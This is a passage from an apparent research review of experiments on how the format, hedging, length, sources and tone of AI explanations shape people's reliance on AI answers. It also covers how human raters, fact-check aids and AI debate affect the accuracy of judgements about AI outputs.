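People rated the one-sided argument the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written it afterwards to defend that answer. They also accepted more wrong answers with the one-sided argument than with anything else. If all the answers had been right, it would have looked about as good as the full reasoning.

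People accepted wrong answers at almost the same rate with the full reasoning (54.0%) as with no explanation (54.2%), which doesn't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that full reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are right. The other differences in acceptance of wrong answers are also small. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between no explanation and arguments on both sides is about seven judgements.

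Helpfulness ratings were a poor guide to how accurately people judged the answers. When shown the full reasoning, people accepted 86.7% of the answers if they found it helpful and 35.6% if they found it unhelpful, but they judged more answers correctly when they found it unhelpful (66.7% against 55.8%). When shown arguments on both sides, they were more accurate when they found the explanation helpful (64.0% against 50.9%).

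### The same reasoning as text and as a graph

These explanations differed in content as well as format. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) kept the content the same in *GRAPHIONALE*, a paper for the interface conference UIST. They had GPT-5.4 write an argument map for each problem, in which premises support or oppose intermediate conclusions that lead to an answer. They presented the map either as text with headings and bullet points or as an interactive graph.

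Each box in the graph held a short phrase, and the colour and style of the lines distinguished support from objections. Readers could expand or collapse branches and hover over a box to see the full sentence. Ten people had helped design the graph by sketching how they would like to see an AI's reasoning. They complained that boxes full of text were no easier to read than paragraphs and that large diagrams were tiring to navigate.

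The main experiment had 204 participants, each of whom saw one format and one kind of problem. The verbal problems included putting seven objects in order and using a list of someone's activities that day to work out when they could have visited a park. The visual puzzles showed a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and participants chose the panel that completed the pattern.

Each person worked through 15 problems, five easy and ten hard. They gave an answer, read the explanation and then could change their answer. In five of the problems, the explanation argued for a wrong answer, which the researchers had given GPT-5.4 to justify. The errors included invented evidence, missing constraints and conclusions that didn't follow. Participants who got more than 70% of the problems right earned a bonus.

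Wang and colleagues used four measures of trust calibration. They call two of them "over-trust" and "under-trust", which correspond to over-reliance and under-reliance.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Appropriate trust | Right AI answers accepted plus wrong ones rejected, divided by all problems |
| Over-reliance | Wrong AI answers followed, divided by problems with a wrong AI answer |
| Under-reliance | Right AI answers rejected, divided by problems with a right AI answer |
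| Error correction | Wrong AI answers replaced with the right answer, divided by problems with a wrong AI answer |

Error correction is more demanding than avoiding over-reliance, because someone who rejects the AI's wrong answer may choose another wrong one.

The first three measures are linked. Let u be a person's under-reliance and o their over-reliance. With ten right AI answers and five wrong ones,

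appropriate trust = [10(1 − u) + 5(1 − o)] / 15 = 1 − (2u + o) / 3

A change in under-reliance therefore counts twice as much as an equal change in over-reliance.

### Better decisions and lower ratings

The graph's effects depended on the kind of problem. The table shows how results with the graph differed from results with text. Ratings run from 1 to 7, and a dash means the researchers report no significant difference.

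| Outcome | Verbal problems | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | −14.4 points | – |
| Under-reliance | – | +18.6 points |
| Error correction | +12.7 points | −23.3 points |
| Appropriate trust | – | −16.5 points |
| Satisfaction | −0.76 | +0.74 |
| Usability | −0.72 | – |
| Learning | −0.82 | – |
| Engagement | – | +0.99 |
| Helpfulness | – | +0.68 |
| Mental effort | +0.53 | +0.94 |

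People with the graph followed fewer wrong answers on verbal problems but were less satisfied. On visual puzzles, they were more satisfied even though they made worse decisions. Choosing formats by satisfaction would therefore have led a developer to the wrong one for both kinds of problem.

The benefit on verbal problems was modest overall. Over-reliance fell by 14.4 points, so each person followed about 0.7 fewer of the five wrong answers on average. The paper's statistical model implies that under-reliance rose by about 2.6 points, or roughly a quarter of one right answer per person. Together, these changes raised appropriate trust by only about three points, which was not significant.

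If the model were more accurate, with nine in ten answers right, and the graph had the same effects, appropriate trust would fall by about one point. The under-reliance estimate is too uncertain to rely on the exact figure, but the calculation suggests that the graph is better suited to a rater looking for mistakes than to someone using a reliable assistant.

On visual puzzles, most of the harm came from people rejecting right answers, nearly two more of the ten with the graph than with text. Wang and colleagues suggest that the graph gave people a feeling of understanding that replaced checking, and made flawed reasoning more credible. Participants did spend less time on each puzzle with the graph (28.2 seconds against 36.7). But if the graph had mainly made explanations more convincing, people should have accepted more right answers too. The results fit better with people finding the graph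 pleasant but hard to use as evidence.

The ratings should also be interpreted with caution. Participants' ratings of their understanding and trust, the two things Malaviya and colleagues had asked about, did not differ significantly between text and graph. Satisfaction ratings were the most clearly out of line with performance. Across nine ratings for each of the two kinds of problem, only the greater mental effort reported with graphs on visual puzzles (p = 0.002) would remain significant after a strict correction for 18 comparisons. That result also shows that self-reports can be informative, since people noticed that the visual graphs were hard work.

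Wang and colleagues say that users preferred the format that helped them less, but no participant saw both formats to compare them. In the study by Lim and colleagues, participants saw every format, and their favourite was also not the one in which they located errors best.

### When a diagram matches the problem

Wang and colleagues explain the reversal with an older idea from cognitive science, that a diagram helps when its structure matches that of the problem. In a diagram of a verbal puzzle, each box can hold one inference, and the lines can show what that inference depends on. A reader can trace the lines to a conclusion that doesn't follow, without keeping the whole argument in mind.

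The graph describes the visual evidence in phrases, for example that the sizes of the left-hand shapes cycle through medium, small and large. To check this, a reader has to remember the phrase, find the shapes in the picture and compare their sizes, then return to the graph for the next step. Participants asked for highlighting on the puzzle itself, and so did more than a quarter of those who commented on the text version.

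This account is plausible, but the formats also differed in how much readers saw at first. The text group saw full sentences, while the graph group saw short phrases and had to hover for the rest. Graph readers who didn't hover would have had less reason to accept a right answer. Testing a graph with full sentences in the boxes would show how much this mattered, although the people who helped design the graph had disliked such boxes.

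Participants' comments suggest why the graph was less popular on verbal problems. Some complained about the number of branches. Thirteen of the 57 people in this group linked their confidence in the design to whether the AI's reasoning was accurate, and one said they stopped trusting the AI after noticing a mistake. If the graph made mistakes easier to see, some of the dissatisfaction may have been with the AI's errors. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* would call this warranted distrust, and a low rating for that reason would suggest that the explanation had worked.

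### Hard problems and people who like to think

The graph's advantage on verbal problems appeared only on hard ones, where it reduced over-reliance by 19.9 points and raised error correction by 18.2 points. Wang and colleagues infer that people benefit from seeing the structure of an argument only when the reasoning is demanding. The experiment could not test this well because only one easy problem had a wrong explanation, so each person's over-reliance on easy problems was measured by a single answer. A direct test of whether difficulty changed the effect of format on appropriate trust also fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

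The researchers also measured participants' "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy effortful thinking, by asking questions such as whether they preferred complex problems to simple ones. The graph reduced over-reliance on verbal problems by 19.5 points among those who scored high, but made no reliable difference among those who scored low.

Across both kinds of problem, people who scored higher on enjoyment of thinking showed a larger drop in over-reliance when they saw the graph, but also a larger rise in under-reliance. The score made no significant difference to the graph's effect on appropriate trust or error correction. People who enjoy thinking may have become more sceptical of every explanation they saw as a graph, rather than better at telling good reasoning from bad.

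Wang and colleagues note that their problems had definite answers and broke down into separate steps, unlike many real decisions, which involve ambiguity or conflicting values. They also tested only one kind of graph. An explanation drawn directly on the puzzle might have helped with the visual problems, so the results don't establish how well diagrams work for visual tasks in general.

### An earlier warning about ratings

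Researchers knew before chatbots arrived that people may prefer an explanation that helps them less. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), people judged whether the fat content of a photographed meal was above a certain percentage. A simulated AI gave them advice that was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either listed the main ingredients it had recognized or showed four photographs of similar meals.

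Sixty-five people used both kinds of explanation. On a five-point scale, they trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients (3.68 against 3.44), and 63% preferred that version. They did about equally well with both when the advice was right, but when it was wrong, they gave the correct answer 63% of the time with the photographs and 48% with the ingredients. This is more direct evidence of a mismatch between ratings and performance than the graph experiment, because the same people rated and made decisions with both formats.

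Buçinca and colleagues also showed nearly the same explanations to 183 other people, who predicted the AI's decision instead of making their own. This time, people trusted the version with photographs more, and 62% preferred it. The researchers suggest that predicting the AI's decision forced people to study the explanations, so they favoured the kind that took less effort. People making their own decisions could ignore the explanations, and they may have taken a list of ingredients as a sign of competence. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

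The ratings of the five rationale formats may depend on the task in the same way. Malaviya and colleagues asked people to assess each rationale, which requires reading it closely. Someone who just wants an answer might skim the same rationale and prefer a different format.

Newer work has also found that explanations can change how people feel or behave without improving their decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations appeared to make people rely more on an AI's predictions, but average accuracy did not improve. Fewer people outperformed the AI when shown persuasive explanations than when shown neutral ones or the prediction alone. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which people rated the most beneficial decision aid least favourably.

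### Ratings that agree with performance

People's ratings sometimes agree with their performance. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 students logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI's answers were right 60% of the time. Students who also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT-5 answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 55.5% for those who saw an expert's explanation and 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer.

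The ChatGPT-5 explanations also received the highest average ratings for understanding, clarity and trust, although the differences in trust were not significant. In this study, a developer who relied on the ratings would have chosen the most useful explanations. Each group had only 20 students. The paper also gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for recovery from the AI's errors, so at least one of them is probably a copying mistake, but the percentages are consistent with one another.

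In a study of visual puzzles by Cohen and colleagues, explanations made students more confident in their answers but no more accurate. The 27 students answered each puzzle three times: on their own, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer, then stayed about the same with the explanation (48.8%). Confidence changed only after the explanation, rising from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

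Like Wang and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues suggest that an explanation works better when it has the same form as the problem, such as words for a verbal argument. But their two tasks also differed in the models used and the quality of the explanations, so the comparison can't show whether matching the form made the difference.

### Why ratings are still worth collecting

An explanation can help only people who read it. Buçinca and colleagues note that trust and preference may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI's explanations, and recommend using ratings to complement performance measures. Wang and colleagues similarly expect satisfaction to affect whether people keep using a system.

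An explanation format that helps its users correct more errors can still lead to fewer corrections overall if many people ignore it. As a hypothetical example, suppose people correct 60% of an AI's errors when they use a graph, 45% when they read text and 20% when they read no explanation. If everyone given the text reads it, but only half of those given the graph use it, the text group corrects 45% of errors and the graph group 40%. The graph leads to more corrections only if more than 62.5% of its group use it.

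This argument is strongest for products people can use as they like. A company that pays raters can require them to open the graph, so it has more reason to choose the format that leads to the best judgments. Even then, it could use ratings of effort to predict whether raters will tire or start to rush during a long session.

Ratings and comments can also help developers improve a format that already works. The people who used graphs for verbal problems asked for fewer boxes and shorter chains of reasoning. A simpler graph might be more popular and still help people find errors, but developers would need to test people's performance again.

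None of these experiments tracked which explanations people kept using after the session. Developers could measure this by making the explanation optional and recording how often people open it, both when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

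## How confidence, length and tone change readers' judgements

Readers can react differently to two explanations with the same layout because one sounds more confident, is longer or links to its sources. Most experiments on these features keep the structure of the reasoning the same, so they come closer to changing one thing at a time than the comparisons of formats do.

### Expressions of doubt

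A hedge is a phrase that expresses doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but". Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges with 404 people, who each answered eight yes/no questions about medicine. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Everyone could also search the web.

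One group saw no AI answers, and another saw them without hedges. In the other two groups, half the answers opened with a hedge that was either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

| Group | Agreement with the AI | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
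| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI significantly less and answered significantly more questions correctly than people who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges had smaller, non-significant effects. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so the study doesn't establish that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones.

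On individual answers, impersonal hedges lowered agreement more than first-person hedges did. In the impersonal group, agreement fell from 84.7% for unhedged answers to 70.9% for hedged ones, compared with a drop from 79.5% to 73.4% in the first-person group.

One possible explanation for these results is that a first-person hedge makes people wary of the whole system, while an impersonal one makes them wary only of the answer it comes with. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group still answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal group and 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. People in the first-person group were also more likely to attribute the doubt to the AI's limitations (20.7% against 7.4%) and less willing to use it again. The researchers did not plan the analysis of wrong answers in advance, so this explanation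 needs its own test.

### When a hedge carries information

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The hedges could still help readers in this experiment because half of the AI's answers were wrong and extra suspicion was often justified.

The same hedges could lower people's accuracy if the AI were right more often. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If nine in ten answers were right and people reacted the same way, hedging answers at random would lower accuracy by an average of about two points with first-person hedges and about nine points with impersonal ones.

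A hedge is informative if the AI is more likely to hedge when its answer is wrong. Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and hedges on 60 of the 100 wrong answers and 90 of the right ones. Then 40% of the hedged answers are wrong, compared with less than 5% of the others. Someone with time to check 150 answers would find 60 errors by checking the hedged ones, but only about 15 by choosing at random.

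Language models have some of the information they would need to hedge this way. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured the probability that three models assigned to their own answers. The models gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one between 75% and 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People who read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right rated the right answer higher only about 60% of the time.

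In a second experiment, 179 people read answers that began with a statement of low, medium or high confidence, regardless of the model's actual confidence. The more confident the wording, the more confident people were in the answer. Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, and found that people were significantly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because this was a simulation based on existing judgements, nobody used a system whose stated confidence was reliable throughout. The study therefore can't show whether people would learn to follow such statements more closely.

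On the multiple-choice questions, matching the wording to the model's confidence let participants know which answers were doubtful but did not improve their own answers, apparently because they knew too little about the subjects. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, but would have been right 39% of the time if they had kept it. In the medical experiment, people could look things up, and more of them reported doing so after a first-person hedge (34.1% against 23.0%). Hedges are therefore probably most useful to readers who can check the answer.

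Small changes in wording may also matter. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on trivia answers 4% of the time when the answers began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few judgements, chance could easily explain the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure", but not the difference between 4% and 96%.

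The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. People may still react to "I'm not sure" in much the same way, but how well the phrase predicts an error depends on the model. Kim and colleagues cite earlier findings that models' unprompted hedges predicted accuracy poorly. A developer can test this in a newer model by comparing the error rates of its hedged and unhedged answers.

A single hedge at the start also doesn't show which part of an explanation is doubtful. If the ferry explanation opens with "I'm not sure", the reader can't tell whether to check the departure time or the length of the crossing. If the hedge were on step 1 instead, the reader would know to check the timetable. None of these experiments tested hedges on separate steps, though.

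### Longer explanations

The second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues also varied length. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and the model's confidence, in about nine words.

People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The researchers calculated that the data were about four times as likely if the true scores were equal as if they differed.

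The longer explanations also gave more reasons, so the experiment measured the effect of those reasons along with the effect of length. To isolate length, researchers would have to add words without adding reasons. The instruction to sound unsure also changed the content. One question was about two carts that collide and stick together, and the correct answer was that they then have the same velocity. In the unsure version, GPT-3.5 suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

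Most participants also lacked specialist knowledge of the subjects. People who considered themselves more knowledgeable were not significantly better at judging the answers, but the researchers didn't test real experts, who might be able to use the extra detail to find mistakes.

### Sources and contradictions

A longer explanation can give readers something to check, especially if it links to sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In their study, 308 people each answered eight factual questions and saw a fictional AI's answer to each one. The AI's answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither, and each person saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, from 1 to 7.

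| Shown with the answer | Agreement, AI right | Agreement, AI wrong | Justification, AI right | Justification, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

Without any support, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly.

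Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. The evidence is stronger for right answers, as agreement with them rose by 11 percentage points. Agreement with wrong answers rose by less than five points, and a simple test of that rise gives p = 0.15. People also rated the justifications for wrong answers just as highly as those for right ones.

Showing sources without an explanation reduced readers' agreement with wrong answers by ten points. It also seemed to increase agreement with right answers, but the researchers do not report that increase as significant on its own. They did find that the effect of sources differed significantly between right and wrong answers, which is good evidence that sources helped people tell the two apart.

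Whether it is best to show explanations, sources or both depends on how accurate the AI is. In the experiment, where half of the AI's answers were right, people were most accurate with sources alone. If 90% of the answers were right and people reacted in the same way, they would be about 74% accurate with both, 72% with only an explanation and 69% with only sources. They would still accept the fewest wrong answers with sources alone, which is a reason to consider giving raters sources without an explanation.

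Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, while 45 clicked on at least one in each of the four tasks that had them. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the links might not explain the whole difference. The sources in this study were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Some participants said that seeing sources made an answer more credible, so fake or irrelevant links could increase trust without helping anyone find an error.

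Explanations may also reduce people's desire to check answers. When the AI was wrong, 65.3% of people who saw only the answer wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 27.6% of those who also saw an explanation. In their study of six reasoning formats from GPT-5, Lim and colleagues similarly report that the formats participants preferred came with high trust and little willingness to verify.

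People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the AI's explanation visibly contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. In one contradictory explanation, the AI answered that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million.

These contradictions occurred naturally in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, and people may have found those three questions easier for other reasons. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the study can't show whether a careless contradiction would make people reject a right answer.

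About seven in ten people accepted the wrong answer even when what they read contained a contradiction. Their task was to answer the question, not to look for errors, so they may have missed contradictions they could have found if asked to look.

### Tone and the imagined author

Raters judge explanations on matters of opinion as well as fact. *The Explanation That Hits Home* (2024) describes interviews with 20 people about explanations of subtle sexism, such as the use of "girl" for a woman at work. It identifies four groups of features that affected how people saw an explanation: tone, grammar, the sophistication of the argument and its relation to the reader. These effects depended on whether people thought a human or an AI had written the explanation.

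*Just Like Me* (Ferguson, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail from the same interviews. Participants read eight scenarios with explanations, four from online discussions and four written by GPT-3, without knowing which were which. They guessed the author of each explanation and rated how relevant, convincing and trustworthy it was.

People found explanations more convincing and trustworthy when they seemed to express a personal opinion or experience, especially one that matched their own. They also took such a match as a sign that a human had written the explanation. Nineteen of the 20 participants compared an explanation with their own opinions at some point, mostly when they thought a person had written it, though the author was often GPT-3.

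Readers' beliefs about who wrote a personal story could also affect whether they counted it as evidence. One participant said a similar argument would be convincing from a woman speaking from lived experience, which implies that an AI's imitation would not be. Another found it unnerving to imagine an AI drawing on its own experience of housework. Several people wanted facts or sources as well as personal views.

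The study can't show how much tone matters by itself, because the eight explanations also differed in topic, argument and position. Ferguson and colleagues also report interview comments rather than changes in ratings. A better test would show everyone the same explanation and tell half of them that a person wrote it. Until then, the interviews are a reason to be cautious about explanations in which a model writes as if it had personal experience, since some readers may give weight to events that never happened.

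### Questions instead of statements

An AI can also leave the conclusion to the reader by turning its explanation into a question, as in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023). For the flawed ferry explanation, the AI might ask, "If the ferry leaves at 8:30 on weekdays, does it follow that it leaves at 8:30 on Sundays?" In the subquestion format that Malaviya and colleagues studied, by contrast, the model answers its own questions.

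The 210 participants judged whether statements were logically valid. Some saw questions from the AI, some saw its verdict and an ordinary explanation, and some got no feedback. Those who saw questions were significantly better at recognizing logically flawed statements than either other group.

This is promising for error detection, but a question can also make someone doubt a sound argument, so the false alarm rate matters too. Readers also need to judge more than logical validity, because a valid explanation can still give the wrong arrival time if it uses the wrong timetable. To ask a pointed question about a weak step, the AI has to identify that step, which it may fail to do when the mistake is its own.

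Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design guidance, recommends the technique for reducing over-reliance but warns that such measures can backfire and should be tested with users. *Questions* (2025) proposes a wider set of questions, partly inspired by Socratic questioning, for a "reflection machine" that would prompt people to think about a decision and the machine's recommendation. These could include questions that don't require the AI to have found its own error, such as what evidence would change the reader's mind.

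### Plausible explanations with nothing behind them

An explanation can also sound reasonable without being faithful. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) called these "bogus explanations" in *My, my, how can I resist you?* and tested them with Eurovision Song Contest entries. Eighty people each read the lyrics of ten old entries, heard a short clip of each song and guessed whether the song had come first or last. They then saw an AI's predictions and could change their guesses.

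The researchers, not an AI, chose the predictions so that exactly half were right and some contradicted the participant's own guesses. They had ChatGPT justify each prediction using a randomly chosen line of the lyrics, and showed these explanations to 40 of the participants.

On average, people who saw explanations and people who saw only the AI's predictions both switched to its prediction in 8% of the cases where it disagreed with them. Fewer people with explanations switched at least once (7 of 40, compared with 10 of 40), but that difference is well within chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.59). The group with explanations had also spent longer on its first guesses and got more of them right (70% against 63%), so it had less reason to switch.

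People who saw explanations reported more trust in the AI than people who didn't see them, even though they followed it no more often. Their median trust score was −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with −0.55 for the other group. Only 31 people completed that questionnaire, so this difference is uncertain too.

The explanations in the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues also defended answers that the researchers had chosen in advance, but they did increase agreement. The results may differ partly because the Eurovision participants had already committed to a guess, which Spillner and colleagues suggest may have made them more attached to their own choices. Participants may also have felt more able to judge a song than an obscure fact.

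Some of the Eurovision explanations praised the singer's delivery or the tempo, even though the researchers had told participants that the AI knew only the artist, country and lyrics. This was a clue that the explanations were not faithful. Of the 23 people who commented on plausibility, 10 found the explanations at least somewhat plausible, and nobody pointed out that the AI could not have heard the music.

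## What help to show people who rate AI outputs

A rater's judgement can be used to train or test an AI, so a mistake may do more harm than one made by a reader who only wanted an answer. Developers can choose what raters see alongside an output, including another AI's analysis of it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested which parts of such an analysis help raters.

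Their raters checked the factual accuracy of 1,918 individual sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The researchers treated the majority view of three specially trained fact-checkers as the correct verdict.

### The parts of an AI fact-check

The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, to check a sentence in five steps. It splits the sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply for each claim and gives a verdict. The table shows a shortened and reworded version of its output for a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C.

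| Part | Strawberry example |
|---|---|
| Search results | Web pages and snippets about strawberries and about daily vitamin C needs |
| Selected evidence | Three quotations: fresh strawberries generally contain 5 to 50 mg per 100 g; raw strawberries contain 58.8 mg per 100 g; adults need 40 mg a day |
| Reasoning | 100 g of strawberries provide 58.8 mg and adults need 40 mg a day, so strawberries are a good source |
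| Verdict | Accurate |
| Confidence | High (95%) |

The reasoning uses the 58.8 mg figure but leaves out the range of 5 to 50 mg. At the bottom of that range, 100 g of strawberries would provide only an eighth of an adult's daily needs. The sentence may still be accurate, but only the quotations give a rater a reason to look further.

Jain and colleagues calculated the AI's confidence score by running the model 50 times on each sentence and discarding outputs in the wrong format, which left about 33. They used the most common verdict as the AI's verdict and the share of outputs with that verdict as its confidence. For example, if the verdict is "accurate" in 20 of 33 outputs, the AI's verdict is "accurate" with 61% confidence.

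### Dividing sentences by the AI's confidence

The AI was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, and the majority of human raters was right on 80.6%. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the human majority, which is still below the AI's score.) But the AI did much worse when its repeated outputs disagreed. It scored 60.5% on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, while people scored 71.3%.

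Jain and colleagues therefore let people decide those 280 sentences and the AI decide the rest. The published scores imply that the AI got about 1,513 of the other 1,638 right. If h is human accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, then

overall accuracy = (1513 + 280h) / 1918

With h = 0.713, this gives 89.3%, which matches the reported result. People decide only about 15% of the sentences, so even a ten-point improvement in their accuracy raises overall accuracy by only 1.5 points.

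The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. The method also can't catch errors that the AI makes consistently. About 205 wrong verdicts remained after the work was divided, about 125 of them on sentences that the AI decided alone.

### Evidence without a verdict

To find out which parts of the fact-check help people, Jain and colleagues compared ten groups of about 72 people each on the low-confidence sentences. One group worked without the assistant, one saw only its search results, and one saw the search results and selected evidence. Six groups saw various combinations of the evidence with reasoning, the verdict and the confidence score. The last group saw two opposed fact-checks. Everyone could do their own research online.

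The table gives the accuracy of individual raters, for the groups whose scores the paper states in its text.

| Shown to raters | All low-confidence sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | – | – |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
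| Two opposed fact-checks | 64.9% | – | – |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%. It suggests that people who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict did worse than chance when the verdict was wrong.

Jain and colleagues measured over-reliance by checking whether help lowered raters' accuracy on sentences where the AI's verdict was wrong. Accuracy fell significantly when raters saw the verdict with a confidence score, with evidence and reasoning, or with all of these together. Showing the verdict alone had no significant effect. Raters over-relied on the AI even though the instructions and the display warned them that it could be wrong.

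Showing raters the quotations the AI selected as evidence, without its reasoning or verdict, was the only form of help that made them more accurate when the AI was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. The quotations may have been useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. Raters who saw only the search results did no better than those without help, so the AI's selection seems to have mattered.

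The best form of help depends on which sentences people receive. At the rates in the table, the version with reasoning and a verdict would work better than evidence alone if the AI were right more than about 74% of the time. The AI was right about 92% of the time on the high-confidence sentences, but it was also more accurate than the raters on those sentences, so they had little to add. Dividing the work between people and the AI sends people the sentences on which the AI's conclusions are least reliable, so hiding those conclusions becomes more useful.

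The overall advantage of evidence is not certain. Its six-point lead over no help (p = 0.023) would not remain significant after a strict correction for nine comparisons with the unassisted group. Evidence did significantly better than the opposed fact-checks and the verdict with confidence, but not significantly better than the other forms of help. Raters were slower with every kind of help than without it, and slowest with search results alone.

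In a follow-up, several people used the evidence to rate each low-confidence sentence. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 84.5%. Dividing the work and using these votes gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, two points more than with unassisted votes. Voting raised accuracy by nine points, more than the six points gained from evidence in the earlier comparison, but it requires paying several people for each sentence.

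### When an explanation replaces the evidence

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on eight claims or do more research. Everyone saw the verdict and a certainty score, and could open two evidence documents on the same page. The share of people who opened all the evidence was 83% without an explanation and 55% to 57% with one, depending on whether the explanation justified the verdict or described the AI's uncertainty.

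Even so, explanations did not significantly change how often people followed the AI, whether it was right or wrong. This doesn't contradict the result from Jain and colleagues, because everyone in the study by Warren and colleagues saw a verdict, so that study can't show what would happen without one. It does suggest that putting evidence on the same page gets more people to read it. In an earlier study of ordinary users, most never clicked the AI's links to its sources.

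Showing raters an AI's verdict causes a further problem when developers use the ratings to test an AI. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label quotations from community discussions by theme, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions did not save time, but people who saw them felt more confident and often adopted them. When the researchers used the resulting labels as the correct answers, the model's measured performance rose significantly.

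The answer key had moved towards the model's suggestions, without any improvement in the model itself. Many of these quotations had more than one reasonable label, so people may have been easier to sway than on a factual question. But the risk is similar wherever raters see a verdict from the system they are testing.

### Two opposed arguments

Showing raters arguments for both answers is one way to include an AI's reasoning without steering them toward one answer. In a proposed method called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI judges between them. Supporters hope debate will let people supervise systems whose work they can't easily check.

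Jain and colleagues tried a short version that showed raters two full fact-checks of each sentence, one with the verdict "accurate" and one with the verdict "inaccurate." This prevented the over-reliance that a single full fact-check caused. But raters did no better than without help on sentences where the AI's own verdict was right, so under-reliance stayed as high.

The raters may have ignored the arguments. The two fact-checks contained twice as much text as the next-longest form of help, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue for both sides. A shorter debate generated by a model trained to do this might have helped more.

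In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a more favourable result with Claude Opus 4.5. Participants judged statements about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate with three short turns per side and chose again.

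Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. In a comparison condition, where a single AI argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve.

The final scores are less impressive than the rise. Going by the percentages, 92 people seem to have judged debates and 80 a single advocate. If the debate group had guessed at random, its score would still have been at least this far from 50% about one time in six. A simple test of the difference between the two groups' final scores gives p = 0.25. The study is good evidence that a debate can change mistaken beliefs, but weaker evidence that it leaves people better informed than a single advocate would.

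The two studies may differ because their participants had different starting points. Someone with a mistaken belief may need to hear the case against it. The raters in the study by Jain and colleagues could already look for opposing evidence online, and they were right about two-thirds of the time without help.

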